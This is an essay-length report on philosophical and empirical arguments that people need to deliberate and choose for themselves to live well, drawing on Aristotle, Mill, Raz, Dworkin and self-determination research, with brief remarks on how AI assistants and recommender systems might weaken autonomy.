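# Human autonomy, deliberation and the good: the argument against coercion and the threat from governments and AI

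## What are deliberation, autonomy and a person's good?

Autonomy, from the Greek words for "self" and "law", means living by one's own aims and judgements and being able to examine and revise them. In the eighteenth century Immanuel Kant made a version of it the foundation of morality, and in the nineteenth John Stuart Mill rested much of his defence of individual liberty on it. Today people invoke it in disputes about medical consent, free speech, schooling and how far the state may protect people from themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), it is a modern conviction that people's ability to govern themselves has basic moral weight, whatever their social position.

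A line of argument with older roots ties autonomy to the question of what makes a life go well, and concludes that coercion does a special kind of harm. Some recent writers extend it to artificial intelligence. In outline:

1. People can reach their good only by deliberating and by acting on their own judgement.
2. Coercion blocks that deliberation, or the action that should follow from it.
3. Coercion therefore attacks a condition of every good a person might pursue, and not just one good among others.
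4. AI can block deliberation and self-directed action too, sometimes by making coercion easier and sometimes without any coercion.

Later sections test each step. *In Defense of Self-Direction*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which supports people building AI, gives a short version of the first step. It argues that friendship, family, wisdom and creative work "cannot be delivered to us ready-made", so people have to pursue them by their own striving. In *Tool or Tyrant*, the institute's chair, Brendan McCord, expresses the fear behind the fourth step, that AI could bring a "soft despotism" after the hard despotisms of the twentieth century. The phrase is Alexis de Tocqueville's, for gentle rule under which citizens gradually lose the ability to govern themselves. How plausible these steps are depends a good deal on what "judgement", "autonomy" and "good" mean.

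### Deliberation

Deliberation here means weighing the reasons for and against one's options in order to decide what to do or what to aim at. A nurse deliberates about whether to give up her permanent hospital post and retrain as a teacher when she weighs the salary she would lose, the work she would rather be doing and the chance that she fails the course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* contrasts the standpoint of deliberation with that of explanation and prediction. An economist with good data might correctly predict that nurses of her age nearly always stay, but that would not settle what she has most reason to do.

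In the classic account of deliberation, the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people deliberate only about what is in their power. No Spartan, for example, deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. So anyone who changes what is in the nurse's power also changes what she can deliberate about. Aristotle defined choice as "deliberate desire", which means wanting something within one's power as a result of thinking it through. On this view, children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose. Aristotle also observed that people consult others on important questions because they distrust their own ability to decide, so the nurse who asks a friend or a careers adviser is still deliberating.

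Aristotle also wrote that we deliberate about means and never about ends, as a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. This is a difficulty for the argument, because if the nurse's ends were fixed in advance, finding the best means to them would be a technical problem that somebody better informed could solve for her. But in a later book of the same work, he says that a person with practical wisdom deliberates well about what contributes to the good life in general, which looks much closer to working out what to live for. The nurse has to decide how much security should matter to her, and she won't find the answer in a training prospectus. The first step of the argument therefore needs the wider definition, which covers aims as well as actions.

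Deliberating well does not guarantee acting well. The nurse may conclude that she ought to apply and then let the deadline pass, which philosophers call weakness of will. This is why the first step mentions both judgement and action.

### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to choose actions and carry them out effectively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception on which it is the capacity to act intentionally, which usually means acting for a reason. Writers on AI tend to add the emphasis on effectiveness. A person can have agency without autonomy. Suppose the nurse installs a careers app and does whatever it prompts. She competently resigns, arranges a loan and passes her exams, but never asks herself whether she wants to teach. Now suppose instead that she has thought it through and is sure she wants to teach, but she has no savings and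 no college within reach has a place for her. She has autonomy, at least in this decision, but lacks the agency to carry it out.

Koralus (2025) writes in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that "agency without autonomy is empty, and autonomy without agency is impotent". Koralus thinks people now face a dilemma between the two, because modern life confronts them with more decisions than they can handle. If they refuse AI help, they may become ineffective, especially in competition with people who accept it. If they accept it, automated recommendations may set their priorities for them, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life".

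McCord uses "human autonomy" more broadly, to mean both freedom of mind and independence from external coercion. Coercion then damages autonomy by definition. If autonomy means only self-rule, it remains an open question whether a coerced person has lost her autonomy, her agency or only some of her options.

Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons be in a relevant sense her own, and not the product of manipulative or distorting influences. Agency requires that she be able to act on those beliefs and values, which means she must have meaningful options. Prunkl drew the distinction because policy documents on AI called for protecting "autonomy" but meant quite different things by it. Protecting authenticity, for example by shielding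 voters from covert manipulation, takes very different measures from protecting agency, for example by letting the passenger of a driverless car overrule it.

Prunkl divides the threats in the same way. The threats to authenticity are manipulation, deception and adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is available. The threats to agency are lost opportunities (a biased algorithm that keeps patients from care), lost freedoms (mass surveillance), paternalism, and the loss of competence that may follow when people routinely hand decisions over. Koralus and Prunkl describe much the same things, and it matters little whether agency is treated as part of autonomy or as separate from it. From here on, this report uses "agency" and "autonomy" with separate meanings, except when discussing Prunkl's scheme.

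It is harder to say what makes a judgement someone's own, since outside influences shape everybody's values. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction are clear failures of autonomy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) records no consensus on why. Harry Frankfurt proposed that people identify with a desire when they have a second-order desire in its favour, meaning that they want to have it and want it to move them. An addict who hates craving a drug does not identify with the craving. But a manipulator could plant the second-order desire too, and the same objection applies to a third-order desire. John Christman's answer, which Prunkl adopts as a guide for AI policy, is that a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after critical reflection. Other philosophers base autonomy on the ability to respond to reasons, or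 to revise one's motives through one's own reasoning.

These accounts differ on the case of a contented addict, who cannot resist the drug and has no wish to. A strict follower of the harmony view would say that she governs herself. She does not, at least if her addiction has left her unable to examine and revise her aims, under a definition that requires this ability, like the one at the head of this section.

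It also matters how much autonomy the argument demands. Philosophers distinguish basic autonomy, the minimal independence and responsibility that most adults have, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody attains. If reaching one's good took the ideal kind, hardly anyone would ever have reached it, so the first step had better concern the basic kind or something not far above it. Self-sufficiency is not part of the requirement either. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, stress that people are born with only the potential for self-rule and need recognition from others to develop it. They add that capacity is not enough: someone perfectly able to direct her own life who never does so is still living by something other than her own judgement. (When engineers call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous, they mean merely that it operates without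 outside control.)

The argument against coercion set out above concerns personal autonomy, which can extend to any part of a life. It differs from Kant's moral autonomy, which is the will's capacity to give itself the moral law. Since that law may not depend on anyone's particular desires or circumstances, it has to be one that every rational being could will. Kant would ask whether the nurse could will the principle behind her resignation as a universal law. Her personal autonomy depends on whether the decision to resign is hers, and it might be hers even if it were selfish or wrong. The two ideas come closest in Kant's essay on enlightenment, which calls on people to use their own understanding "without direction from another". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this passage to personal autonomy but notes that Kant's account belongs to his moral philosophy.

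### Three accounts of a person's good

A person's good is what makes their life go well for them. This is different from moral goodness, since giving to charity may be admirable whether or not it benefits the giver. Since Derek Parfit's work in the 1980s, philosophers have usually sorted theories of a person's good into three families, and choice plays a very different role in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out all three, along with the standard objections.

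Hedonists hold that a good life is one with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this account, choosing for oneself has no value of its own and is useful only if people are the best judges of what they will enjoy, or if they enjoy choosing. If the nurse would be equally happy whether she picked teaching or an employer assigned her to it, the two lives are equally good for her. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection. The machine would supply whatever experiences a person most valued, such as writing a great novel, and the person would never know that none of it was real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because we want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. Hedonists can answer that this intuition is itself useful, because people get more pleasure from activities when they value them for more than the pleasure. This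 answer has some force, so the thought experiment does not refute hedonism as quickly as people often think.

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. This gives her authority over her own good, since her desires determine what it is. It is less clear that she has to deliberate, because someone else could satisfy her desires for her, and some desires are poor guides. In one standard case, an orphan raised in a monastery can stay a monk or leave to become a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives, and he may well be worse off for it. Cases like this push desire theorists towards the desires people would have if they were fully informed, and an adviser who knows more than the monk might then seem entitled to choose for him. But on the usual form of the theory, he can benefit only from the satisfaction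 of a desire he actually has. Giving him a life he would want if he knew more does him no good until he comes to want it, and one ordinary way people come to want something new is by trying things out and thinking about them.

The third family, objective list theories, holds that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. It includes theories of flourishing. In Aristotle's version, the characteristic activity of human beings is exercising reason, and the human good lies in exercising it well. Nobody can do that for someone else, so choice is part of the good itself, which gives the argument's first step its strongest support. Aristotle's view is contestable, though, because what makes someone an excellent human being may not be what is best for that person. Other theorists put autonomy on the list as one good among several. That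 claim is weaker than the argument needs, because other goods can outweigh autonomy and a list without it is coherent. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them. This is related to the endorsement constraint, the claim that nothing improves a life unless the person living it accepts it as valuable.

So people read the word "only" in the first step differently. A hedonist can accept it, at most, as a rough generalisation about what makes people happy, which evidence could overturn. An Aristotelian takes it to describe what a good life consists of. The Cosmos Institute, reading Mill, claims that autonomy both helps to bring about flourishing and is part of it. No theory of the good settles by itself what people may do to one another. Someone can consistently think that the nurse is wrong about her own good and that nobody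 may interfere with her.

### Coercion, assistants and recommenders

Coercion is making someone act, or stopping them from acting, by force or by a threat to make them worse off. Kiener's *Coercion* similarly defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A manager who threatens to ruin a nurse's reference unless she stays in her job is coercing her, though distinguishing threats from offers and warnings is harder than this example suggests.

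Two kinds of AI system matter most for the fourth step. An AI assistant answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This gives the model wide knowledge but does not make it helpful, so developers train it further, and one common method uses people's approval. People see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a "reward model" that gives each answer a score, r, such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores therefore mean even odds, and a two-point lead means that about 88 per cent of raters would choose A. Developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores. Ratings from ordinary users, such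 as a thumbs-up, can feed the same process. Developers also use other signals, such as whether code passes its tests, but there is no such test for a question like the nurse's.

A recommender system selects items from a large stock, such as videos, posts or job adverts, and ranks them for each user. Typically, one stage narrows the stock to a few hundred candidates. A second stage predicts how likely the user is to click on, watch or share each candidate, and ranks the candidates by a weighted total of these predictions. The system is trained on records of what users did before, so it infers their approval from their behaviour, even if they never expressed it.

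Neither method measures whether a person has reasoned well or would stand by the result. Prunkl argues that finding out whether a system manipulates its users requires learning whether they endorse their decisions when they have a chance to reflect, as well as watching what they do. When a nurse scrolls through hospital vacancies after a night shift, her clicks are good evidence of what she will click on next week but rather poor evidence of whether she wants to stay in nursing.

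## Why would people need to judge for themselves to reach their good?

Philosophers have given three main arguments that people need to judge for themselves to reach their good. The knowledge argument is that people know their own good better than anyone else does, or are better placed to discover it. The development argument is that judgement improves with use and declines without it, so people who always let others decide become less able to live well. The constitutive argument is that choosing is itself part of the good, so nobody can give a person a fully good life by choosing for them.

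John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains versions of all of these, sometimes within a single paragraph. In the chapter on individuality, Mill explains why adults shouldn't follow a custom merely because it is the custom. The people who formed it may have had too little experience, or misinterpreted the experience they had. Even if they interpreted it correctly, the custom may suit only ordinary circumstances and characters, and some people's are unusual. These are worries about knowledge, and a better custom would remove them. Mill then adds that following even a sound custom that suits them gives people no practice in judging, because they exercise their judgement only when they make a choice.

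### Who knows a person's good?

Mill states the knowledge argument most fully in the chapter on the limits of society's authority. He claims that even the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else could have, and cares more about how their life turns out. Society has to rely on general presumptions. These may be false, and even when they are true, officials may misapply them to a particular person. A hospital's personnel department might know that most nurses who retrain as teachers come back within five years, but it doesn't know how a particular nurse feels at the end of a shift.

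Mill thought people gain such knowledge partly through "experiments of living", in which they learn what different ways of life are worth by trying them.

A small example shows how far this argument applies. Suppose that 100 people must each take up career X or career Y, and that X would be best for 60 of them and Y for the other 40. A rule could send everyone into X. Alternatively, people could judge for themselves, with each choosing correctly 80 per cent of the time, or an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time could decide for them.

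| Who decides | Well placed, of the 60 suited to X | Well placed, of the 40 suited to Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uniform rule (everyone does X) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Each person, 80% accurate | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| An adviser, 90% accurate | 54 | 36 | 90 |

People do better here by judging for themselves than by following the rule because they differ so much. If X had been best for 85 of the 100, the rule would have given 85 people the best option, while their own judgement would still have given it to only 80. With two options, letting people judge is better than a uniform rule whenever their accuracy is higher than the larger group's share of the population. Mill's argument therefore works against uniform rules for varied people, which is mostly how he used it, but it doesn't work against the adviser.

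People who hear the adviser and then make up their own minds will do better than the adviser only if they can often tell which disagreements they are right about. Suppose the adviser's mistakes are independent of theirs. In 74 of the 100 cases the two will agree, and they will be right in 72 of those. In the other 26, the adviser will be right 18 times and the person 8 times, so a person who always follows her own opinion will be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as without the adviser. Sometimes she can tell that she is right, for instance when she knows something about herself that the adviser has no record of. That gives her a reason to listen to the adviser and keep a veto, but it is far from showing that she needs to judge for herself.

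Mill's point about who cares most is harder to answer. Suppose the adviser earns a commission on career X and secretly sends half of the people she has judged suited to Y there instead. She has judged 42 people suited to Y and is right about 36 of them. Diverting half of the 42 misplaces 18 people and, by luck, corrects 3 of her mistakes, so the number of people placed correctly falls from 90 to 75, and people would have done better on their own. Since they can't see the commission, they need to use judgement to check the adviser. This is a serious practical reason for people to keep exercising their judgement, though it would no longer apply if the adviser were demonstrably honest.

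Mill's idea of experiments in living offers another defence of judging for oneself. An adviser's knowledge of careers has to come from people who tried them, so if everyone had always deferred, advisers would know much less. But this only shows that a society needs some people to experiment, not that each person needs to do so for her own good. Mill thought that only a few people's experiments were likely to improve on established practice.

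If knowledge were all that mattered, people should defer to an honest adviser who knew better as soon as they found one. Gerald Dworkin reaches a similar conclusion in *Paternalism* about Mill's case against interfering with people for their own good. He finds two kinds of argument in Mill, a utilitarian one about consequences and one based on the absolute value of free choice. He argues that the utilitarian one can establish only a presumption against interference, never an absolute ban. A defender of self-direction who wants more than a presumption has to rely on the development argument or the constitutive argument.

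### Judgement that grows with use

Nobody's accuracy changes in the table above. Aristotle, Humboldt and Mill all thought that it would, depending on who did the deciding.

In the second book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares virtue to a craft. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and in the same way they become just by doing just acts. But a just person must also know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character. Similarly, a person may write a grammatical sentence by luck, or because somebody told her what to write, without knowing grammar. If an adviser supplied every just decision, the people who followed the advice would do just things without becoming just.

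Opponents of coercion cannot easily rely on Aristotle, though. He thought that people need practice, but he was willing to see them forced into it. He held that lawgivers make citizens good by training their habits, and that most people need laws backed by penalties well into adulthood, because they respond to punishment more readily than to argument.

Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian scholar and statesman, wrote a treatise on the limits of state action in the early 1790s. He argued that what people do only under instruction never becomes part of them, and that they do it with mechanical exactness instead of real energy. People whom the state often leads, he thought, come to give up gladly what initiative they have left, because they feel that someone else has taken over their worries. *On Liberty* quotes his view that the end of man is "the highest and most harmonious development of his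 powers" into a consistent whole, and that this requires "freedom, and a variety of situations". Variety matters because someone who is free but has only ever seen one way of life has little on which to practise judgment. The Cosmos Institute describes the role Humboldt left for government as that of an umpire, rather than the shepherd others had wanted.

Mill adopted Humboldt's ideal and gave it a psychological basis, arguing that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Anyone who chooses his own plan of life must observe, foresee the results of his options, gather material for a decision, discriminate between the options and have the firmness to stick to his choice. Someone who lets the world choose for him needs only the ability to imitate. Mill thought that his contemporaries, by asking what people of their rank usually did, had ended up with no inclinations except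 customary ones.

Mill makes an exception for rules that stop people from injuring others. These rules develop people's feelings for others, so their character gains at least as much as it loses. He thinks restraint in matters that affect nobody else develops only whatever strength a person gains by resisting it.

The development argument is partly a prediction, and it takes evidence to show whether a given kind of help weakens a given kind of judgement. The muscle analogy may not hold everywhere. Practice improves judgement when people find out fairly soon whether they were right, but people choose a career only a few times and never learn how the other one would have gone. The argument also does not show that people should decide everything themselves, since handing over the choice of a pension might leave more time for thinking about a marriage.

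People who learn by judging for themselves can also end up with worse results than if they had followed an adviser. Suppose that the 100 people face a series of such decisions, and that their accuracy starts at 80 per cent and rises by two percentage points each round, while the adviser's stays at 90 per cent. After ten rounds the adviser has made 900 good placements and the people have made 890, and they draw level only in the eleventh. If they learned more slowly, or the adviser also learned, they might never catch up. If judgement is valuable only for getting good results, it is unclear why people need to use their own when an adviser's is better.

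Mill concedes that a man might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without using his own faculties, but asks what would then be "his comparative worth as a human being". He imagines automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, try cases and say prayers, and says it would be a considerable loss to exchange actual men and women for them, even though he thought most people were stunted. Here he is claiming that developed judgement is worth having whatever it produces, and no longer predicting that people who don't choose will choose badly later. This constitutive claim is open to the same objection as Aristotle's account of the good, that excellence may not benefit the person who has it.

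### Choosing as part of the good

Giving a crossword enthusiast the completed grid doesn't help her, because she wanted to solve it herself. On the constitutive view, much of what makes a life good is also activity that people have to do for themselves.

Joseph Raz gave one of the most influential versions in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. They need the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz illustrates the need for adequate options with two imaginary characters who make choices all day but cannot shape their lives. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to survive, but he can choose only such things as whether to eat now or later. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her choices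 are all momentous, but they are all about staying alive.

Independence is a separate condition because someone could have plenty of good options and still live under another person's direction. Raz thought autonomy adds to a life only when people use it to pursue something good. He did not think choosing something makes it valuable, so a man who freely chooses cruelty is no better off for having chosen it freely.

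The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) reached the endorsement constraint by another route, which *Liberal Equality and Ethics* (Clayton, 2002) sets out. Dworkin held that living well means responding rightly to the challenge of one's circumstances. The right response varies with those circumstances, so a life of courtly virtue might have been very good in twelfth-century Bohemia but would not be in Brooklyn now. If the value lies in the response as well as its results, then a person's motives matter. Dworkin says that people have "ethical integrity" when they live out of the conviction that no other life open to them would clearly be a better response. Someone who expertly carries out the activities of a life she thinks wrong for her lacks this integrity, and Dworkin concludes that those activities do not benefit her.

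*Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) quotes Will Kymlicka, another liberal philosopher, on the political consequence. Kymlicka argues that outsiders can't improve someone's life by making her follow values she rejects, so a policy that tries to help people by overriding their beliefs about value defeats itself. On this view, endorsement is necessary but not sufficient for a good life. Dworkin allowed that a contented couch potato may be wasting his life.

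Clayton distinguishes identifying *with* one's life from identifying its value *for oneself*. Dworkin's example is a child whose parents force her to take piano lessons and who comes to accept that the lessons made her life better. She now identifies with her playing, although she never chose it. If a good life requires only endorsement, other people may choose for her as long as she later endorses their choice. Deliberation is indispensable only if a good life requires people to work out for themselves what is valuable. Dworkin made this stronger demand too, and called it the most important part of the challenge.

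The Cosmos Institute's essay, a 2025 restatement of the tradition, combines Aristotle, Humboldt and Mill. It argues that since autonomy is part of flourishing, gains in welfare from paternalism "cannot simply outweigh its loss". That doesn't follow, because pleasure may also be part of a good life, and people sensibly give up some pleasure for other things. To show that nothing can make up for lost autonomy, one would have to show that other goods stop counting without it. The endorsement constraint would establish something close to that if it were true.

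### Is the endorsement constraint true?

A man who thinks that friendship is a weakness may still have colleagues who like him, cover for him when he is ill and sit with him after his father dies. If the constraint holds strictly, none of this makes his life go better, which is hard to believe. A defender can reply that the man does endorse some of what his colleagues give him, such as comfort and getting well, and that their company helps him as a means to those. The defender can add that friendship must be mutual, so if he gives nothing back, he has no friends to benefit from. These replies answer many supposed counterexamples but not all of them, and believers in objective goods, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls perfectionists, reject the constraint.

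Thomas Hurka, a perfectionist, distinguishes a strong version of the constraint from a weak one. On the strong version, which he calls absurd, an activity loses all its value if the person doing it doesn't think it good. In discussing this objection, Sládeček mentions Kafka, who was dissatisfied with his extraordinary work. The example weakens the constraint less than it seems to, because the constraint concerns what is good for Kafka, not how good his novels are. His novels could be masterpieces without having done him any good.

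On the weak version, endorsement only adds value. This is far more believable, but it no longer rules out compulsion. Suppose endorsement doubles what an activity is worth to someone. An evening of philosophy worth 5 without endorsement would then do a reluctant reader more good than an evening of television worth 2, which his endorsement raises to 4.

In one of Hurka's cases, the compulsion doesn't go against the person's values. A philosopher believes he should be reading philosophy but can't stop watching television, and his wife makes him stop. Sládeček answers that he might accept this from a wife or a room-mate but not from the police. That is a good reason to distrust the police in this role, but it concerns who may interfere and doesn't answer Hurka's claim that the reading did the man good.

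Hurka also imagines ten activities ranked by value and a law that forbids only the worst. People can still live by their own judgment, choosing among the other nine, and if the tenth was worthless or evil, they seem to have lost nothing. Sládeček replies that they may have lost a simple pleasure, which counts for something. He also objects to Hurka's example, the belief of some people that homosexuality is an intrinsic evil, because such a ranking reflects one group's doctrines. The problem of knowledge arises again here, because the argument for the ban depends on the ranking being right, and the people who make such rankings have often been badly wrong.

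Clayton takes no position on whether Dworkin's account of living well is right, but points out that even if it is, it excludes little. A government could still subsidise the ways of life it considers valuable. This would change the prices of options without removing any of them or forcing anyone to live by values they rejected. The objection that people who follow the subsidy can't take full credit for working out what is worth doing would apply equally when private philanthropists pay to promote a cause. If the constitutive argument is sound, then, it counts against compulsion much more clearly than against influence.

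Wilkinson (2003) argues in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* that when people are seriously mistaken about how to live, the constraint sometimes has implications that are impossible to believe, and that a version narrow enough to avoid them permits paternalism that Dworkin meant to exclude. For example, a woman might see no value in learning to read because she falsely believes that reading causes blindness. The constraint would then imply that literacy could do nothing for her, which is incredible. A defender may say that her rejection doesn't count because it rests on a factual error. But people reject a great many things partly because of some factual error, and every exemption of this kind could be used to justify overruling them.

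Wilkinson also thinks that the constraint gives no sensible results when people change their minds. If a person's opinion at the time counts, the piano lessons did the child no good, however grateful the adult is for them. Wilkinson cites Derek Parfit's example of poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse as they age. If later opinions count, such a poet could destroy the value of his good years just by losing his taste, which would be odd. A defender of the constraint might rely on whichever opinion was better informed. That seems right about the poet, but it makes the value of his life depend on how sound the judgement was, when the original idea was that it depended on the judgement being his.

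Dworkin rested his main argument on integrity. But people ordinarily lose their integrity by betraying their own convictions, not by being overpowered. A Jehovah's Witness whom doctors force to accept a blood transfusion hasn't betrayed his convictions. If he asks for one in spite of his faith, he has acted against them, yet Dworkin thought his right to autonomy entitled him to get it. Wilkinson thinks this case reveals a weakness in the step from integrity to autonomy. Dworkin could answer that he gave "integrity" a special meaning and that nobody who lives under compulsion is living out of conviction. This is fair, but it shows only that a compelled life lacks one good thing, not that everything else in it is worthless.

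### Endorsement under pressure

People can endorse what is bad for them because others have worn them down. Sládeček describes girls in a community that expels those who seek higher education or refuses to marry them. Some of the girls will come to approve of this arrangement without anyone using physical force. If approval were all that mattered, the community would have improved their lives by breaking their resistance.

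Dworkin's answer, as Clayton reports it, is that a change of mind is genuine only if it comes from a person's reflective appreciation of the merits of different lives. That excludes the girls who have been frightened into agreement, and probably those who have never heard of an alternative. It does not necessarily exclude the pianist, if she later weighed music against other things and was glad of it. Some philosophers are more lenient. Wilkinson notes that Wayne Sumner thinks endorsement can be authentic even when it began in indoctrination.

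If approval doesn't count when it is a product of pressure, disapproval produced by pressure shouldn't count either. A girl whose elders taught her to despise schooling hasn't rejected it in the sense Dworkin's account requires, so the endorsement constraint doesn't protect her from an official who makes her attend. This may be welcome for children, but it is dangerous for adults, because anyone who wants to overrule a woman can say that her upbringing determined her values.

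Philosophers disagree about how to avoid this danger. Some, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, add a test of what a person values. By this test, a woman who believes in her husband's natural authority is not autonomous, however carefully she has thought about it, because she fails to recognise her own equal standing. Others look only at how she came to hold her values, because they fear that testing the values themselves reserves autonomy for people whose way of life the theorist likes. Sládeček's treatment of the girls seems the most sensible in practice, since it leaves this dispute open but makes fewer people's fates depend on it. The state may add to the girls' options, tell them about other lives and criticise the tradition, but it may not punish those who know of the alternatives and still choose the traditional role.

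But some people appear to live well in societies that put little weight on choosing. A farmer's son might inherit his father's fields in a village where every son does the same, marry the woman his family picked, and die respected and content. Mill considered a more extreme case, the Calvinist who believes that self-will is the great offence and that all human good lies in obedience. He answered that if a good being made people, it is more plausible that this being gave them their faculties to use. A believer might well agree but say that obedience is the proper use of those faculties.

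Raz avoids the difficulty by limiting his claim. As Wilkinson notes, he holds that well-being requires autonomy only in certain cultures. Where people expect to choose their work, their home and their spouse, someone who can't choose will do badly, just as someone who can't read does badly in a society that relies on documents. On this view, the farmer's son didn't need autonomy. The reply is plausible, but if it is right, the claim that people can reach their good *only* by deliberating is not true of human beings in general. A defender of the general claim could insist that the farmer's son did deliberate, about his crops, his quarrels and how to raise his children. No doubt he did, and probably no recognisably human life goes well without some deliberation of this kind, but this is much less self-direction than Mill had in mind.

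### Judgement and other people

All these arguments concern one person judging her own life, and critics, many of them feminist philosophers, object that nobody becomes capable of this alone. A child learns to weigh reasons by arguing with people who take her seriously, in a language that others made. Defenders of "relational" accounts of autonomy build on such facts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they waver between claiming that good relationships help cause and sustain autonomy and claiming that being autonomous partly consists in having such relationships.

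The causal claim is hard to deny. Contempt can destroy a person's trust in her own judgement, and without some self-trust she won't act on what she concludes. The stronger claim faces counterexamples. Runaway slaves pursued freedom while the people and institutions around them violently denied that they could decide anything, and it would be perverse to say that they lacked autonomy because others didn't recognise it. Self-trust also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since people can be overconfident.

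Even the causal claim changes the argument against coercion in some respects. If everyone's judgement originally comes from other people, "her own judgement" can't mean judgement free of influence. Kymlicka's more reasonable test is that a person should be able to question any practice and possibly reject it. She can question practices one at a time, without ever standing outside all her attachments at once.

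People need teaching as well as freedom from interference. Mill assumed that the young need teaching and training, and he thought only people who had reached maturity had the right to interpret experience in their own way. Without teaching, few people would be able to use their freedom, even in a state that never threatened them.

The relational view also implies that people's ability to judge for themselves can be damaged without coercion. A husband who ridicules his wife's opinions for twenty years, without ever threatening her, may leave her unable to make up her mind. Coercion can also harm people who aren't coerced themselves. When a government jails a teacher, her students and friends lose someone they used to think things through with.

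## Do people in fact do better when they choose for themselves?

Mill compared judgement to a muscle and said that ordinary people know best what suits them. Both are claims about how people work, and psychologists and economists have tested claims like these for decades, mostly with questionnaires and sometimes with experiments.

### People who act willingly

The largest body of research is on self-determination theory, which the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in the 1980s. They hold that everyone has basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence (feeling effective) and relatedness (feeling close to others), and that people do well when they satisfy these needs and badly when they can't.

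Researchers measure autonomy by asking people how much they agree that, for example, they feel free in the things they take on, their decisions reflect what they really want, or most of what they do feels like an obligation. The same people rate their satisfaction with life, or how often they feel cheerful or anxious. The researchers calculate how strongly the two sets of ratings correlate.

Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) combined 881 samples, totaling 443,556 people, to see how people fare when others support these needs. A manager can do this by offering choices and explaining requests instead of applying pressure. People with more support reported much higher well-being but performed only slightly or moderately better. The well-being result covers support for all three needs together, so a nurse whose manager gives her choices may be happy mainly because the manager likes her.

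Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed the theory's many meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. They concluded that the meta-analyses strongly support the theory in workplaces, health care, parenting and education, though they acknowledged limitations of method. Ryan co-founded the theory and worked on both projects, so confirmation from researchers with no stake in it would be stronger evidence.

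Some cultural psychologists object that autonomy is a Western preoccupation, but as a general claim about well-being this looks wrong. *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being*, a comparison of older adults in China and France, explains that if the objection were right, autonomy should do more for the well-being of Western people, and closeness to others should do more for Eastern people. Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2017), in *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, tested the prediction about autonomy by pooling studies from the United States and East Asia, and found a moderate correlation that did not differ reliably between the two. Slemp and colleagues also found broadly stable results across cultures. Among young people, Vite, Patall and Chen (2024) even found a stronger link between autonomy and well-being in more collectivist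 countries. However, they also found some support for the objection, since autonomy was more closely tied to the absence of ill-being in the United States and Canada than in East Asia.

These researchers may not be studying what philosophers call autonomy. In self-determination theory, a person is autonomous when she acts willingly and endorses what she does. A novice who gladly obeys her abbess counts as autonomous, while a freelancer who makes all her own decisions out of guilt does not. Philosophers usually also ask whether a person can examine and revise her aims. The farmer's son who never considered any other life would probably score high on these questionnaires, and the contented addict might too.

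Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) gave word puzzles to American children aged seven to nine. Children of European descent solved the most when they had picked the type of puzzle themselves, but children of Asian descent solved the most when they believed their mothers had picked it. Supporters of self-determination theory can answer that the children of Asian descent had made their mothers' choice their own and so were acting willingly. That is plausible, but it weakens the argument against coercion. If willing action is what matters, people can act willingly without choosing, and the theory's success across cultures is poor evidence that they need to deliberate.

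Most of the studies are correlational, so they can't show whether freedom makes people happier. A cheerful person is likely to rate both her life and her freedom generously. Happy employees may earn their managers' trust and get more freedom as a result, and good health or a secure childhood could produce both happiness and freedom.

Experiments can, in principle, test whether people do better when they choose for themselves. In the 1970s Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran one in an American nursing home. An administrator told 47 residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and these residents could choose a film night and had a plant to look after. The administrator told 44 residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. Nurses who did not know about the experiment rated the first group as happier and more active.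 Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 had died, compared with 13 of the 44. The result is famous and suggestive, but the difference in deaths falls short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Langer and Rodin also assigned whole floors to each treatment, so other differences between the floors might explain the results.

### Freer countries

Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, compared countries to test whether money or autonomy matters more for well-being. They gathered nearly forty years of studies, covering 420,599 people in 63 countries, that used standard questionnaires on psychological distress, anxiety and burnout. They chose these over happiness surveys because people in some cultures are more willing than others to call themselves happy. They measured autonomy with an index of how individualist a country's values are, built from three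 international value surveys.

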